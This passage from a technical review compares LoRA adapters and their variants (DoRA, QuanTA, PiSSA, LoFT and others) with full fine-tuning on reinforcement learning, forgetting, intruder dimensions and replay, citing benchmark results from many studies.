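Kazakov and Javat also compared full fine-tuning with two alternatives to ordinary LoRA, DoRA and QuanTA. DoRA is the variant from the Sardinian project. QuanTA builds the update from several small tables of numbers, so the update can have a high rank with few trained weights. Both alternatives trained less than 0.6% as many weights as the model has.

| Method | First run | Second run | Third run | Average |
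|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 64.5% | 73.2% |
| DoRA, rank 16 | 84.0% | 76.6% | 62.5% | 74.4% |
| QuanTA | 84.0% | 76.2% | 65.2% | 75.1% |

In the first run, DoRA and QuanTA scored almost 7 points higher than full fine-tuning. Over three runs, the averages differ by less than 2 points, and changing only the seed could shift a score by more than 10 points, so Kazakov and Javat conclude only that the two adapters are competitive with full fine-tuning. The three-run comparison leaves out ordinary LoRA, but in the first run the rank-1 adapter scored 79.3%, slightly above full fine-tuning.

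LoRA did less well on logic puzzles, where a rank-8 adapter solved 11.8%, compared with 19.1% for full fine-tuning and 20.6% for QuanTA. This is one of the few reinforcement learning results in which full fine-tuning clearly beat LoRA, and it comes from outside mathematics. However, Kazakov and Javat ran each method only once on the puzzles.

On recent AIME problems, by contrast, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 1.35%, while the LoRA, DoRA and QuanTA models scored between 10 and 11%. The fully fine-tuned model may have overfit to the DeepMath problems, although the test has only 60 questions.

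The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of adapter. On the hard DeepMath problems, no adapter brought Llama 3.1 8B or Apertus 8B, an independently developed open model, above 4%. Kazakov and Javat suggest that the difference is related to pretraining, since Qwen3-8B was trained on more than twice as much text. A simpler explanation, based on the information argument, is that a model that almost never succeeds gets almost no information from its scores. Kazakov and Javat did not try full fine-tuning on these two models, so the adapters may not have been the cause of the poor results.

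Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026), in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, come closest to showing that reinforcement learning needs a high rank. They trained five models with up to 1.5 billion weights, each for less than 24 hours on one graphics processor. Models with rank-8 adapters learned little. Rank-256 adapters worked best for the general-purpose models and for DeepScaleR, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. DeepScaleR's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.9% to 40.0%. But training at rank 256 badly damaged a model specialised in mathematics.

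Khan and colleagues conclude that the small adapters lacked capacity. But a full pass through their 7,000 problems, with eight attempts at each, supplies at most 56,000 bits, far less than a rank-8 adapter should be able to hold. Some runs may have had fewer than 300 updates, so the small adapters could instead have needed more training time or a higher learning rate. The study has no comparison with full fine-tuning, which did not fit in the processor's memory.

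### More attempts and richer feedback

By the same arithmetic, a rank-1 adapter on a model the size of Llama-2-7B holds about 5 million bits, so a reinforcement learning run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would roughly fill it. An ordinary rank-16 adapter would take about 80 million attempts to fill.

Richer feedback could use up an adapter's capacity sooner. A step-by-step reward scores each part of a solution, and in distillation a stronger "teacher" model can score every token. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Gernitis, tested whether such feedback requires a higher rank. Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH with three kinds of feedback, using full fine-tuning and adapters of five ranks from 1 to 256, and ran each combination three times. Before this training, the model solved about 37.5% of the test problems.

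| Feedback | Rank 1 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 55.0% | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| Each step (best score during training) | 46.7% | 51.0% | 48.3% |
| Each token, from a teacher | 42.7% | 43.0% | 42.0% |

Rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning with every kind of feedback, within the noise of a test with only 100 problems. Training on step-by-step rewards later collapsed at every rank and in full fine-tuning. Writing more steps raised the reward, so the model's solutions grew until they hit the length limit before reaching an answer. A larger adapter would not have prevented this, because the fault was in the reward.

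The runs were too short to properly test the link between information and rank, though Gernitis concludes that the experiment refutes it. Each run consisted of 1,600 attempts of up to 1,536 tokens, for a maximum of about 2.5 million tokens. At one bit per token, even the teacher's feedback would total no more than about 2.5 million bits. A rank-1 adapter on this model has about 1.1 million weights and could hold nearly all of that, and a rank-4 adapter could hold several times that much.

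Distillation can work with adapters far smaller than rank 1. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained a rank-64 adapter on Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning. They then used that model as the teacher for a copy of the base model with a TinyLoRA adapter. The teacher gave feedback on each token of the copy's own attempts. The copy kept 84 to 97% of the teacher's accuracy across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, even after the researchers rounded each trained weight to one of five values.

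During training on mathematics, this method earned about 10% more reward than training TinyLoRA directly by reinforcement learning. Richer feedback therefore made a tiny adapter more useful, although counting bits alone would suggest that richer feedback needs a larger adapter. How far the model has to change matters more than the amount of feedback. Here the teacher and student shared the same base model, and an adapter held everything the teacher had learned.

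Distillation from a different, much more capable model could require a larger change. Fireworks' *Make Kimi K3 Yours* lists "broad distillation" among the cases where full fine-tuning is still worthwhile, along with training on many unrelated tasks at once, continued pretraining, and new languages or domains. The company doesn't give test results for these cases.

### Long agent tasks

An agent may take hundreds of actions before it gets a score. If that score is a single pass or fail, a long task provides no more information about the reward than a short one, so length alone shouldn't require a larger adapter. Thinking Machines points out that an algorithm could learn much more from each attempt if it also trained the model to predict what its environment will do, so this reasoning wouldn't apply to every training method.

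Adapters have worked on short agent tasks. In the database experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the model could query the database for up to five turns before giving its final answer, and the small adapter came close to its teacher's performance. *Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system with four rank-32 adapters on one frozen model. The adapters come to specialise in different kinds of behaviour during training.

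These tasks are much shorter than a day of software work and may not require an agent to learn much. An agent that has to master an unfamiliar programming tool may need to store more, but it is unclear how much it can learn from final scores alone.

### Models with trillions of weights

Developers have used adapters for reinforcement learning on Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI with 2.8 trillion weights. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes a 12-hour run on mathematics problems with a rank-32 adapter. Most of K3's layers have 896 alternative feed-forward blocks. In each of those layers, the adapter has one matrix shared by all the blocks and a separate second matrix for each block.

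After 60 updates, K3 solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, up from 13, and it was still improving when the run ended. The run used only 3,840 attempts, so the scores can have provided at most about 3,840 bits of information. K3 probably didn't learn much new mathematics from so little feedback. LMSYS allowed 4,096 tokens per solution and counted anything longer as wrong, so part of the gain may have come from learning to finish within the limit.

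Fireworks trained adapters for K3 on two simple tasks. In one, the model had to combine a few numbers to reach a target, and its reward rose from about 80% of the maximum to nearly 100% within about ten updates. In the other, it had to cross a grid one move at a time without falling into a hole. It succeeded in about half its attempts at first and almost all by the end.

Full fine-tuning is also possible at this scale. The company Applied Compute trained all of K3's weights on a long programming task, although each saved checkpoint took up around 28 terabytes (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026, *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*). Within a day and 50 updates, K3 matched the performance that a model of about 300 billion weights had taken several days to reach. Feng and Bertoncini did not report an adapter run on the same task, and neither LMSYS nor Fireworks reported full fine-tuning on theirs. Adapters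 clearly work on a model of this size, but none of these runs shows whether full fine-tuning would have worked better.

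## Do adapters protect what the model already knew?

Training a model on new material can damage abilities it already had, which researchers call forgetting. The title *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* leaves open whether an adapter forgets less only because it learns less. If so, a developer could get the same protection by stopping full fine-tuning early. If an adapter forgets less for the same amount learned, that would be a reason to choose it even when the developer has the resources for full fine-tuning.

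Adapters sometimes forget less largely because they learn less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training BERT on several tasks in turn. LoRA forgot less, but full fine-tuning still ended with higher average accuracy (64.5% against 59.5%). In other experiments, adapters forgot less at equal performance, but this advantage depends on the subject and the training settings, and it can reverse.

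### General ability after code and mathematics

Biderman and colleagues tested their trained models on three multiple-choice benchmarks that have little to do with code or mathematics. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. In WinoGrande, it works out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and in ARC-Challenge, it answers school science questions. The table gives the average of the three scores, and a lower average means more forgetting.

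| Training | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code pretraining, 20 billion tokens | 0.617 (rank 256) | 0.545 |
| Code instruction tuning | 0.509 (rank 64) | 0.414 |
| Mathematics pretraining | 0.616 (rank 256, 20 billion tokens) | 0.613 (16 billion tokens) |
| Mathematics instruction tuning, 16 epochs | 0.567 (rank 256) | 0.559 |

Adapters preserved much more general ability than retraining all the weights when the model was trained on code, but hardly any more when it was trained on mathematics. The mathematical web pages caused the least forgetting of the four datasets, perhaps because their large share of English prose kept the model's old abilities in use while it learned the new material.

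These scores alone don't distinguish between the two explanations, because the rank-64 adapter also learned less code than the fully fine-tuned model did. To compare the methods at the same level of learning, Biderman and colleagues plotted each model's score on the new subject against its general score, with one point for each length of training.

The resulting curves favour LoRA for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics. In code pretraining, full fine-tuning had forgotten more than LoRA at any HumanEval score both reached, although LoRA needed more tokens to get there. In code instruction tuning, the rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and forgot less. In mathematics pretraining, the curves roughly overlapped until 4 billion tokens, when full fine-tuning's GSM8K score rose sharply without any extra forgetting. In mathematics instruction tuning, the curves were close,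 with full fine-tuning slightly ahead.

So LoRA learning less can't explain the code results. But Biderman and colleagues found a different pattern for each dataset and were reluctant to conclude that LoRA and full finetuning offer fundamentally different trade-offs.

They also tested whether older ways of restraining training would work as well as an adapter. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and attention dropout randomly switches off parts of the attention calculation. On the code instructions, adding either one to full fine-tuning made little difference to how much the model learned or forgot, while the rank-256 adapter learned as much and forgot less. This is a fairly weak test of LoRA, because weight decay pulls a fully fine-tuned model's weights towards zero rather than back towards their values in the base model, so there is little reason to expect it to preserve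 old abilities.

LoRA also kept the model's answers more varied than full fine-tuning did. In 50 attempts at each HumanEval problem, the fully fine-tuned model wrote fewer distinct programs than the base model, and the LoRA model fell in between. The measure is crude, because programs that differ only in formatting count as distinct, but it suggests that LoRA changed the model's behaviour less.

### Intruder dimensions

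Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the methods more directly in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. They trained RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks, on which LoRA and full fine-tuning reached equivalent accuracy, then measured how well each model still predicted a sample of its original training text. LoRA had forgotten less on all six tasks. Classification is easy for a language model, but because the two methods were equally accurate, LoRA's lower forgetting can't be due to learning less.

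The researchers then looked for a difference in the weights. They took the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix before and after training, and compared the directions of the components, called singular vectors, by cosine similarity. Two vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0. A singular vector y of the updated matrix is an intruder dimension if

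max cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where the xᵢ are all the singular vectors of the original matrix and ε is a chosen threshold. In other words, even the closest original vector is a poor match. Shuttleworth and colleagues checked the ten strongest vectors in each updated matrix and added up the intruders over the whole model.

An intruder can lie within the space that the original vectors cover, as a new mixture of them. For example, a vector made of equal parts of 4096 original vectors has a similarity of only 1/64 to each of them. As an intruder, that mixture has become one of the directions the matrix responds to most strongly.

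LoRA models had many intruders, while fully fine-tuned models had almost none, even with ε set as high as 0.6 to 0.9. In the trained Llama-2-7B models supplied by Biderman and colleagues, intruders appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but a rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics had none.

To find out whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix and left everything else alone. If it has directions u and v and strength σ, the new matrix is

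W' + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Setting λ to 1 leaves the intruder unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes it. For a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics instructions, setting λ to 0.3 reduced forgetting by 33.3% and lowered accuracy on the new task by 0.1%. Strengthening the intruders increased forgetting.

This is good evidence that the intruders did harm and that the adapter didn't need them at full strength, but weaker evidence that they are uniquely harmful. The control was to weaken an original singular vector of similar strength, which increased forgetting. But that vector holds something the model learned in pretraining, so weakening it was bound to hurt. A stricter control would shrink an equally large part of the adapter's update that is not an intruder.

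Intruders also can't explain why full fine-tuning usually forgets more than LoRA. They account for part of LoRA's forgetting, but full fine-tuning hardly produces any intruders, so it must forget in some other way.

### When LoRA forgets more

LoRA can forget more than full fine-tuning if its learning rate is too high. Shuttleworth and colleagues found this when they trained rank-8 adapters on MNLI at several learning rates. Higher rates produced more intruders and more forgetting. The number of intruders correlated strongly with forgetting (rank correlation 0.97) but not significantly with test accuracy.

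The constant α had a similar effect. The researchers tried fixing it at 8 instead of setting it to twice the rank. The adapters did equally well on the new task, but they had intruders at every rank and forgot more.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out how strong an adapter can be before intruders appear. Suppose we multiply the whole adapter by a number s, so that s = 1 is the adapter as trained. A weak component blends into the directions that W already has, while a strong one emerges as a new leading direction. The predicted crossing point for each matrix is

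s* = θ / ((α/r)σ₁(BA))

where σ₁(BA) is the strength of the strongest component of BA, and θ is a critical strength calculated from the singular values of W alone. If s* is below 1, the trained adapter has already crossed the threshold. The prediction was within a factor of two of the measured value for 82% of the matrices. That is less impressive than it sounds, because using each adapter's median measured threshold for all its matrices did equally well. But the formula requires no such measurements, and it also predicted fairly well which matrices would contain intruders.

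Full fine-tuning avoids intruders because its update is spread too thinly to reach the threshold. In two models that Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned, the update was spread over roughly 350 to 385 directions, and its strongest new component was 100 to 200 times too weak to become an intruder.

Base models respond very differently to the same settings. At rank 256, 91% of the adapted matrices in Mistral-7B had intruder dimensions, compared with none in OLMo-2-7B. Mistral's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 4.71. Halving the learning rate reduced that rise to 1.12 and increased GSM8K accuracy from 64.6% to 68.8%, so much of the forgetting had brought no benefit. Halving the rate made little difference on a Qwen model that was already below its threshold. A developer who chooses LoRA's learning rate by task score alone may therefore cause more forgetting than necessary.

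LoRA did worse on both counts in a project to teach a model Brazil's official clinical guidelines. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on articles, paraphrases and questions that other language models had written from 178 guidelines. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and with full fine-tuning plus replay, in which half the training text was ordinary web pages.

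| Training text | Method | Clinical questions | Average of five other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 27.9% | 68.8% |
| From one model | Full fine-tuning | 66.3% | 66.9% |
| From one model | LoRA | 65.2% | 62.8% |
| From one model | Full fine-tuning with replay | 65.6% | 67.4% |
| From four models | Full fine-tuning | 86.3% | 64.1% |
| From four models | LoRA | 77.1% | 61.1% |
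| From four models | Full fine-tuning with replay | 80.0% | 64.3% |

LoRA learned less than plain full fine-tuning and forgot more with both amounts of text. Its largest loss was in following instructions, where its score fell from 79.7% to 68.6% with the smaller dataset, while full fine-tuning's fell to 75.8%. Abonizio and colleagues suggest intruder dimensions as the cause, but they did not check the weights for them. They don't give the adapter's rank or learning rate, so it is also plausible that the update was too strong.

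### What each method prefers to learn

Two models with the same accuracy may rely on different features of the data. *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning*, an ICLR 2026 paper, reports that full fine-tuning tends to learn the simplest features that fit the new task (a "simplicity bias"), while LoRA favours features that were already common in the pretraining data (a "similarity bias").

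Suppose nearly all the positive reviews in a training set end with an exclamation mark. On this account, full fine-tuning would be more likely to rely on the punctuation, and LoRA on the tone of the writing, which is already familiar to the base model from pretraining. A bias toward familiar features could help explain why LoRA often forgets less and why it does worse on material unlike the pretraining data. The link to forgetting is an inference, though, because the paper's claim is only about which features each method learns.

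The similarity bias can be consistent with the finding that LoRA adds unfamiliar directions to the weights, because an unfamiliar direction can be a new mixture of old ones. An adapter could therefore depend on familiar features and still combine them in a way that disrupts other uses of the same matrix.

### Adapters that aim to preserve knowledge

Some researchers have redesigned the adapter to interfere less with what the model knows. *LoRA-Null* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that an adapter adds BAX to a layer's output, where X is the layer's input. If AX is close to zero for inputs that involve general knowledge, the adapter barely changes the layer's output for them, whatever B contains.

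They ran 256 general-knowledge questions through the model and recorded the inputs to each layer. They then found the directions in which those inputs were weakest and built A from them. In one version they also froze A, so training could not move it away from those directions. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B after training on mathematics instructions. TriviaQA and NQ Open test general knowledge.

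| Method | TriviaQA | NQ Open | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.5 | 18.8 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 46.6 | 3.2 | 50.6 |
| LoRA | 46.0 | 1.2 | 43.0 |
| LoRA-Null, A frozen | 51.2 | 9.7 | 45.0 |

LoRA-Null kept most of the model's performance on TriviaQA and about half on NQ Open. It learned slightly more mathematics than ordinary LoRA, though full fine-tuning learned the most. The NQ Open result somewhat overstates how much LoRA-Null preserves, because the 256 questions came from that dataset, but the TriviaQA result doesn't have this problem.

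Tang and colleagues used the same instruction datasets as Biderman and colleagues and found the same difference between code and mathematics, this time using tests of factual knowledge. After training on code, ordinary LoRA scored 48.4 on TriviaQA and full fine-tuning scored 41.4, with almost equal HumanEval scores. After training on mathematics, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and retained no more knowledge on either test.

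Another option is to keep the adapter's shape unchanged and penalise harmful changes during training. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) describes a penalty that uses sample data to estimate which changes would damage old abilities. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting further but made the model learn more slowly or learn less.

Careful tuning may matter as much as a new design. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) compared six kinds of adapter after searching for a good learning rate for each. Ordinary LoRA limited forgetting most consistently. DoRA usually scored a little higher on the new task but forgot somewhat more, and PiSSA, which starts from the strongest components of the base weights, often forgot considerably more. Methods that preserved the geometry of the original weights more exactly did not reliably preserve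 more ability. The comparison included neither LoRA-Null nor full fine-tuning. Li and colleagues found that only seven of 64 papers on adapter methods clearly documented a separate learning-rate search for each method, and Lee, Ko and colleagues also found few that did. Many claims of better retention may therefore partly reflect tuning.

### Replaying old data

A developer can reduce forgetting without changing the adapter by mixing old material into the new training data, which is called replay. In the Brazilian project, full fine-tuning with replay caused slightly less forgetting than without it, and much less than LoRA. Replay also reduced learning somewhat, and with the larger dataset it lowered the score on clinical questions by 6 points while barely improving the other tests. Abonizio and colleagues replayed mostly English web pages, and Portuguese text might have worked better. They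 did not try replay with LoRA, so the comparison doesn't show whether an adapter would regain an advantage if both methods used replay.

Replay can help adapters. In *GAIN* (2026), GPT-2 Large learned one domain after another with a rank-8 adapter. Its performance on earlier domains became 11.7% worse without replay, but 13.7% better with replay of only 16 stored sequences from each earlier domain.

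Riemer, Miehling and colleagues at IBM (2025) found in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* that ordinary LoRA could badly damage Qwen models even on small datasets, although the adapters had less than 0.5% as many weights as the models. They nearly eliminated the damage by penalizing the model for how far its predictions moved from the base model's and by replaying public web text, which stood in for the original training data that developers of open models rarely publish.

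The penalty takes less memory with an adapter than with full fine-tuning. It requires the base model's predictions throughout training, and full fine-tuning would need a second copy of the model in memory to supply them. With LoRA, the training program can get them by temporarily switching off the adapter.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning seems to cause much less forgetting than supervised training, even without an adapter. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. As reinforcement learning improved the new skill, scores on six unrelated tests stayed almost unchanged. Supervised training achieved similar gains only by lowering those scores.

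What best predicted forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the base model's. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the KL divergence,

KL = average of log(p₀/p)

taken over answers drawn from the base model, where p₀ is the probability the base model gives an answer and p is the probability the trained model gives it. If the two models behave identically, the result is zero.

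A small image experiment shows why the training method affects this distance. A network was shown a picture of a digit and had to answer with any digit of the same parity, odd or even. In supervised training, the label for a picture of a 3 might be 7, even though the network would already have answered 3, which is also correct. Reinforcement learning rewards either answer, so the network can keep the one it already tends to give. When the researchers chose supervised labels that were as close as possible to the network's existing tendencies, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

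In this experiment, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of the size of the weight change explained 34 to 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. The weight changes had full rank under every training method, so keeping old abilities does not require a low-rank update.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights. Removing the KL penalty that many reinforcement learning programs include made little difference in most of their experiments. The protection came from training on answers the model had just written itself. Supervised training also caused much less forgetting when the current model wrote new answers at the start of each epoch, which takes less compute than reinforcement learning.

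If reinforcement learning causes little forgetting, an adapter has little to prevent, though it may still help in some runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which LoRA changed the weights about a seventh as much as full fine-tuning did. Full fine-tuning caused a serious loss of ability, which the account links to changes in the embedding and output layers. LoRA left those layers untouched. This is a more promising explanation than the smaller weight change, because Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of the change predicted forgetting poorly. However, a developer could also freeze those layers during full fine-tuning.

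### Switching the adapter off

An adapter causes forgetting only while it is active. If an operator keeps it separate, requests that don't need the new skill can go to the unchanged base model. After full fine-tuning, offering the same choice means running a second complete model. Merging the adapter makes the forgetting part of the model until someone undoes the merge. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping adapters separate because LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning when they merged one adapter after another.

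Turning the adapter on and off doesn't help when a single request needs both the new knowledge and an old ability. A doctor might ask the Brazilian model for a dosage in a particular format. The model is worse at following the formatting instructions with the adapter on, but much less likely to know the dosage with it off.

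## Do higher-rank and reshaped adapters close the gap and stay removable?

Researchers have proposed dozens of LoRA variants meant to learn more than the original, but some also alter the base weights, which could make the update harder to remove. He et al. implemented more than 50 of these variants in one code library and compared 20. When they tuned ordinary LoRA as carefully as the others, most of the variants' advantage disappeared. Most variants can still be removed, although some require the developer to store more than the trained A and B matrices.

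### Changing how the adapter learns

The simplest variants keep the shape of LoRA's update and change only the scaling or the training. rsLoRA divides α by the square root of the rank:

W' = W + (α/√r)BA

With an α of 16 and a rank of 128, the usual formula multiplies BA by 0.125, while rsLoRA multiplies it by 1.41. The argument for the square root assumes plain gradient descent, where each weight moves in proportion to its gradient (the signal that gives the direction and strength of the change). The multiplier s scales both the gradient that reaches B and the adapter's output, so the output changes in proportion to s²r. This stays constant as r grows if s is proportional to 1/√r.

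Most developers train with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. This cancels one of the two factors of s, so the output changes in proportion to sr, and by the same argument α should be divided by r, as usual. With Adam, rsLoRA mainly gives large adapters a stronger multiplier, which a developer could also get by raising α.

LoRA+ uses two learning rates, typically 16 times higher for B than for A:

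A ← A − ηG_A, B ← B − 16ηG_B

G_A and G_B are the gradients for A and B. If both matrices share one learning rate in a very wide model, their updates can't both contribute a steady amount to the output. LoRA+'s theory is that A's learning rate should shrink as the model gets wider, while B's should not.

Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues (2025), in *LoFT*, tried to make every training step as close as possible to the step that full fine-tuning would take. LoFT updates A and B in turn, which removes the by-product term ΔB·ΔA. It also rescales the gradients, so that when B moves and A stays fixed, the weights change by

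W' ← W' − ηGP, where P = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A

G is the gradient for the whole matrix, and P keeps only the part of it that an adapter with this A can express. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares. As A changes, those averages no longer refer to the same directions, so LoFT converts them at every step. At full rank, LoFT is identical to full fine-tuning with AdamW, a common version of Adam.

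Tastan and colleagues trained three models on eight commonsense tests with rank-16 adapters. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | LoRA | DoRA | LoFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 73.6 | 71.1 | 76.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 68.7 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.6 |

LoFT's 12-point lead over LoRA on Llama-2-7B is probably due to a failed LoRA run. The LoRA model scored 50% on yes-or-no questions and 59% on a test with two options per question, little better than guessing. On Llama-3-8B, where all three methods trained properly, LoFT led by less than a point.

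LoFT depends most on converting Adam's averages. Without this step, the score of a rank-4 adapter on LLaMA-7B fell from 74.95 to 50.64. Updating A and B together instead of in turn lowered the score only to 74.68, so the by-product term did little harm in these runs. Tastan and colleagues attribute this to small training steps.

Their comparisons with full fine-tuning used other models. On four image datasets, full fine-tuning averaged 75.9%, LoRA 75.5% and LoFT 76.1%. When they trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, full fine-tuning reached a perplexity of 29.5, while rank-4 adapters reached 34.8 with LoRA, 33.0 with rsLoRA and 36.2 with LoRA+. rsLoRA closed about a third of the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, and LoRA+ widened it. But each experiment used the same learning rate for every method, and the GPT-2 rate of 0.0002 is probably too low for LoRA.

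At rank 16, a training step with LoFT also took 3.2 times as long as with LoRA and used 26% more memory. A simplified version that leaves the averages of squared gradients unconverted took 1.3 times as long as LoRA and scored only 0.1 points lower than full LoFT.

A developer can also replace Adam with Muon, an algorithm that makes each update about equally strong in all its directions. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) tested this on Llama-2-7B. Switching LoRA from Adam to Muon left its GSM8K score at about 59.6% and raised its HumanEval score from 27.9% to 29.5%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. Full fine-tuning dropped from 61.7% to 57.4% on GSM8K, apparently because Muon disrupts models that were pretrained with Adam. LoRA therefore beat full fine-tuning in mathematics when both used Muon, but only because full fine-tuning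 got worse.

### Starting from the base weights

*PiSSA* (2024) avoids LoRA's slow start, which comes from setting B to zero, by starting the adapter from the r strongest components of the base matrix. If B₀A₀ is the sum of those components, training freezes what remains of W and adjusts copies of B₀ and A₀:

W' = (W − B₀A₀) + BA

At the first step BA equals B₀A₀, so the model behaves like the base model, but both matrices can learn immediately. MiLoRA does the same with the weakest components. LoRA-GA takes its starting values from the gradients on a sample of the training data, which makes its first gradients about 100 times larger than LoRA's.

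At low learning rates, these methods learn much faster than LoRA. At 0.000001, He and colleagues' LoRA-GA model scored 64.1% on GSM8K, compared with 57.4% for PiSSA and 52.8% for LoRA. Raising LoRA's learning rate has a similar effect. At its best rate, LoRA scored 75.5%, while PiSSA reached 72.9% and LoRA-GA 72.0%.

### Changing the form of the update

DoRA separates the length of each column of the weight matrix from its direction. If wⱼ is column j of W and δⱼ is column j of (α/r)BA, the new column is

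w'ⱼ = mⱼ(wⱼ + δⱼ)/‖wⱼ + δⱼ‖

The double bars stand for length. Training adjusts A, B and the number mⱼ, which starts as the original column's length. DoRA's designers had found that LoRA tends to make large changes to length and direction together, while full fine-tuning has a slight tendency to pair larger changes in one with smaller changes in the other. They separated length from direction to bring LoRA closer to full fine-tuning.

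In the commonsense comparison above, DoRA beat LoRA by 11 points on one model, lost by 2.5 on another and tied on the third. On the image datasets, it trailed full fine-tuning by a point, slightly more than LoRA did. These differences are due more to learning rates than to DoRA itself. In their own test, He and colleagues found that DoRA took twice as long to train as LoRA and used 76% more memory. Recomputing intermediate results reduced the memory use but slowed training further.

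MoRA arranges the trained weights as a square instead of two thin strips. In its simplest form,

W' = W + EMC

where C compresses the input by a fixed rule, M is a small trained square matrix and E expands the result again. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a rank-8 LoRA adapter has 65,536 weights. The same number fills a 256 by 256 square, so the update can have a rank of up to 256.

QuanTA reaches still higher ranks by splitting the row and column numbers into digits. A matrix with 4096 rows needs three digits from 0 to 15 to number them, much as a clock uses hours, minutes and seconds. The entry in row (i₁, i₂, i₃) and column (j₁, j₂, j₃) is

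ΔW = Σ T₁[i₁, j₁] × T₂[i₂, j₂] × T₃[i₃, j₃]

where the T's are small trained tables and the sum runs over several versions of them. Even with one version of each, three 16 by 16 tables can produce an update of rank 4096 from only 768 trained numbers. A rank-1 LoRA adapter for the same matrix has 8,192.

QuanTA is still less flexible than full fine-tuning, because with 768 numbers it can represent only a tiny fraction of all full-rank matrices, and a useful update may not be among them. Kazakov and Javat found that DoRA and QuanTA stay stable in some reinforcement learning runs where large LoRA adapters fail. But full fine-tuning may concentrate its updates in fewer directions than DoRA and QuanTA do, so spreading an adapter's update across more directions doesn't necessarily bring it closer to full fine-tuning.

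MELoRA is a more direct test of rank, because it doubles the rank without adding weights. It splits the adapter into two smaller ones, each handling half the inputs and half the outputs. In He and colleagues' experiments, this raised the rank from 8 to 16, but MELoRA's best scores were 72.0% on GSM8K and 45.9% on HumanEval, below LoRA's 75.5% and 48.2%. The higher rank probably didn't make up for the lost connections between the two halves.

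### Building up rank over several rounds

ReLoRA trains one small adapter after another. At the end of each round it merges the adapter into the weights and starts a new one:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + (α/r)BₜAₜ

After t rounds of training rank-r adapters, the total update can have a rank of up to t × r. Each restart clears Adam's running averages and raises the learning rate again from zero. But nothing forces a new adapter to learn new directions, so the actual rank may be much lower.

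He and colleagues merged the adapter three to five times in each run, for a total rank of at most 40. ReLoRA did best at a fairly low learning rate, where it scored 71.9% on GSM8K. At LoRA's best learning rate, 0.0005, ReLoRA scored 41.9%. These short runs suggest that the restarts make training less stable, but they are a poor test of whether ReLoRA helps when training on billions of tokens.

GaLore has no adapter at all. It compresses the gradient, lets Adam work on the compressed version, and expands the resulting step to change every weight:

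W ← W − ηP·Adam(PᵀG)

P contains the r strongest output directions of a recent gradient, and the training program recalculates it from time to time. Each step has low rank, but steps taken with different versions of P can add up to a dense update. GaLore saves memory during training because Adam's running averages take up much less space. He et al. describe GaLore but do not include it in their comparison.

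### What is left after equal tuning

Li and colleagues mostly avoid ranking variants by their published scores because the models, datasets and tests differ too much for fair comparisons. He and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by running every method under the same conditions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 mathematics examples and, separately, on 100,000 code examples. LoRA had rank 8, and most variants had a similar number of trained weights. They ran each method at eight learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001.

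| Method | GSM8K, learning rate 0.00005 | GSM8K, best rate | HumanEval, best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 70.1 | 75.5 | 48.2 |
| rsLoRA | 71.9 | 74.7 | 47.9 |
| LoRA+ | 74.7 | 75.6 | 47.6 |
| PiSSA | 72.2 | 72.9 | 47.4 |
| DoRA | 71.8 | 74.5 | 47.2 |
| ReLoRA | 71.9 | 71.9 | 47.0 |
| RandLoRA | 74.2 | 75.6 | 50.3 |

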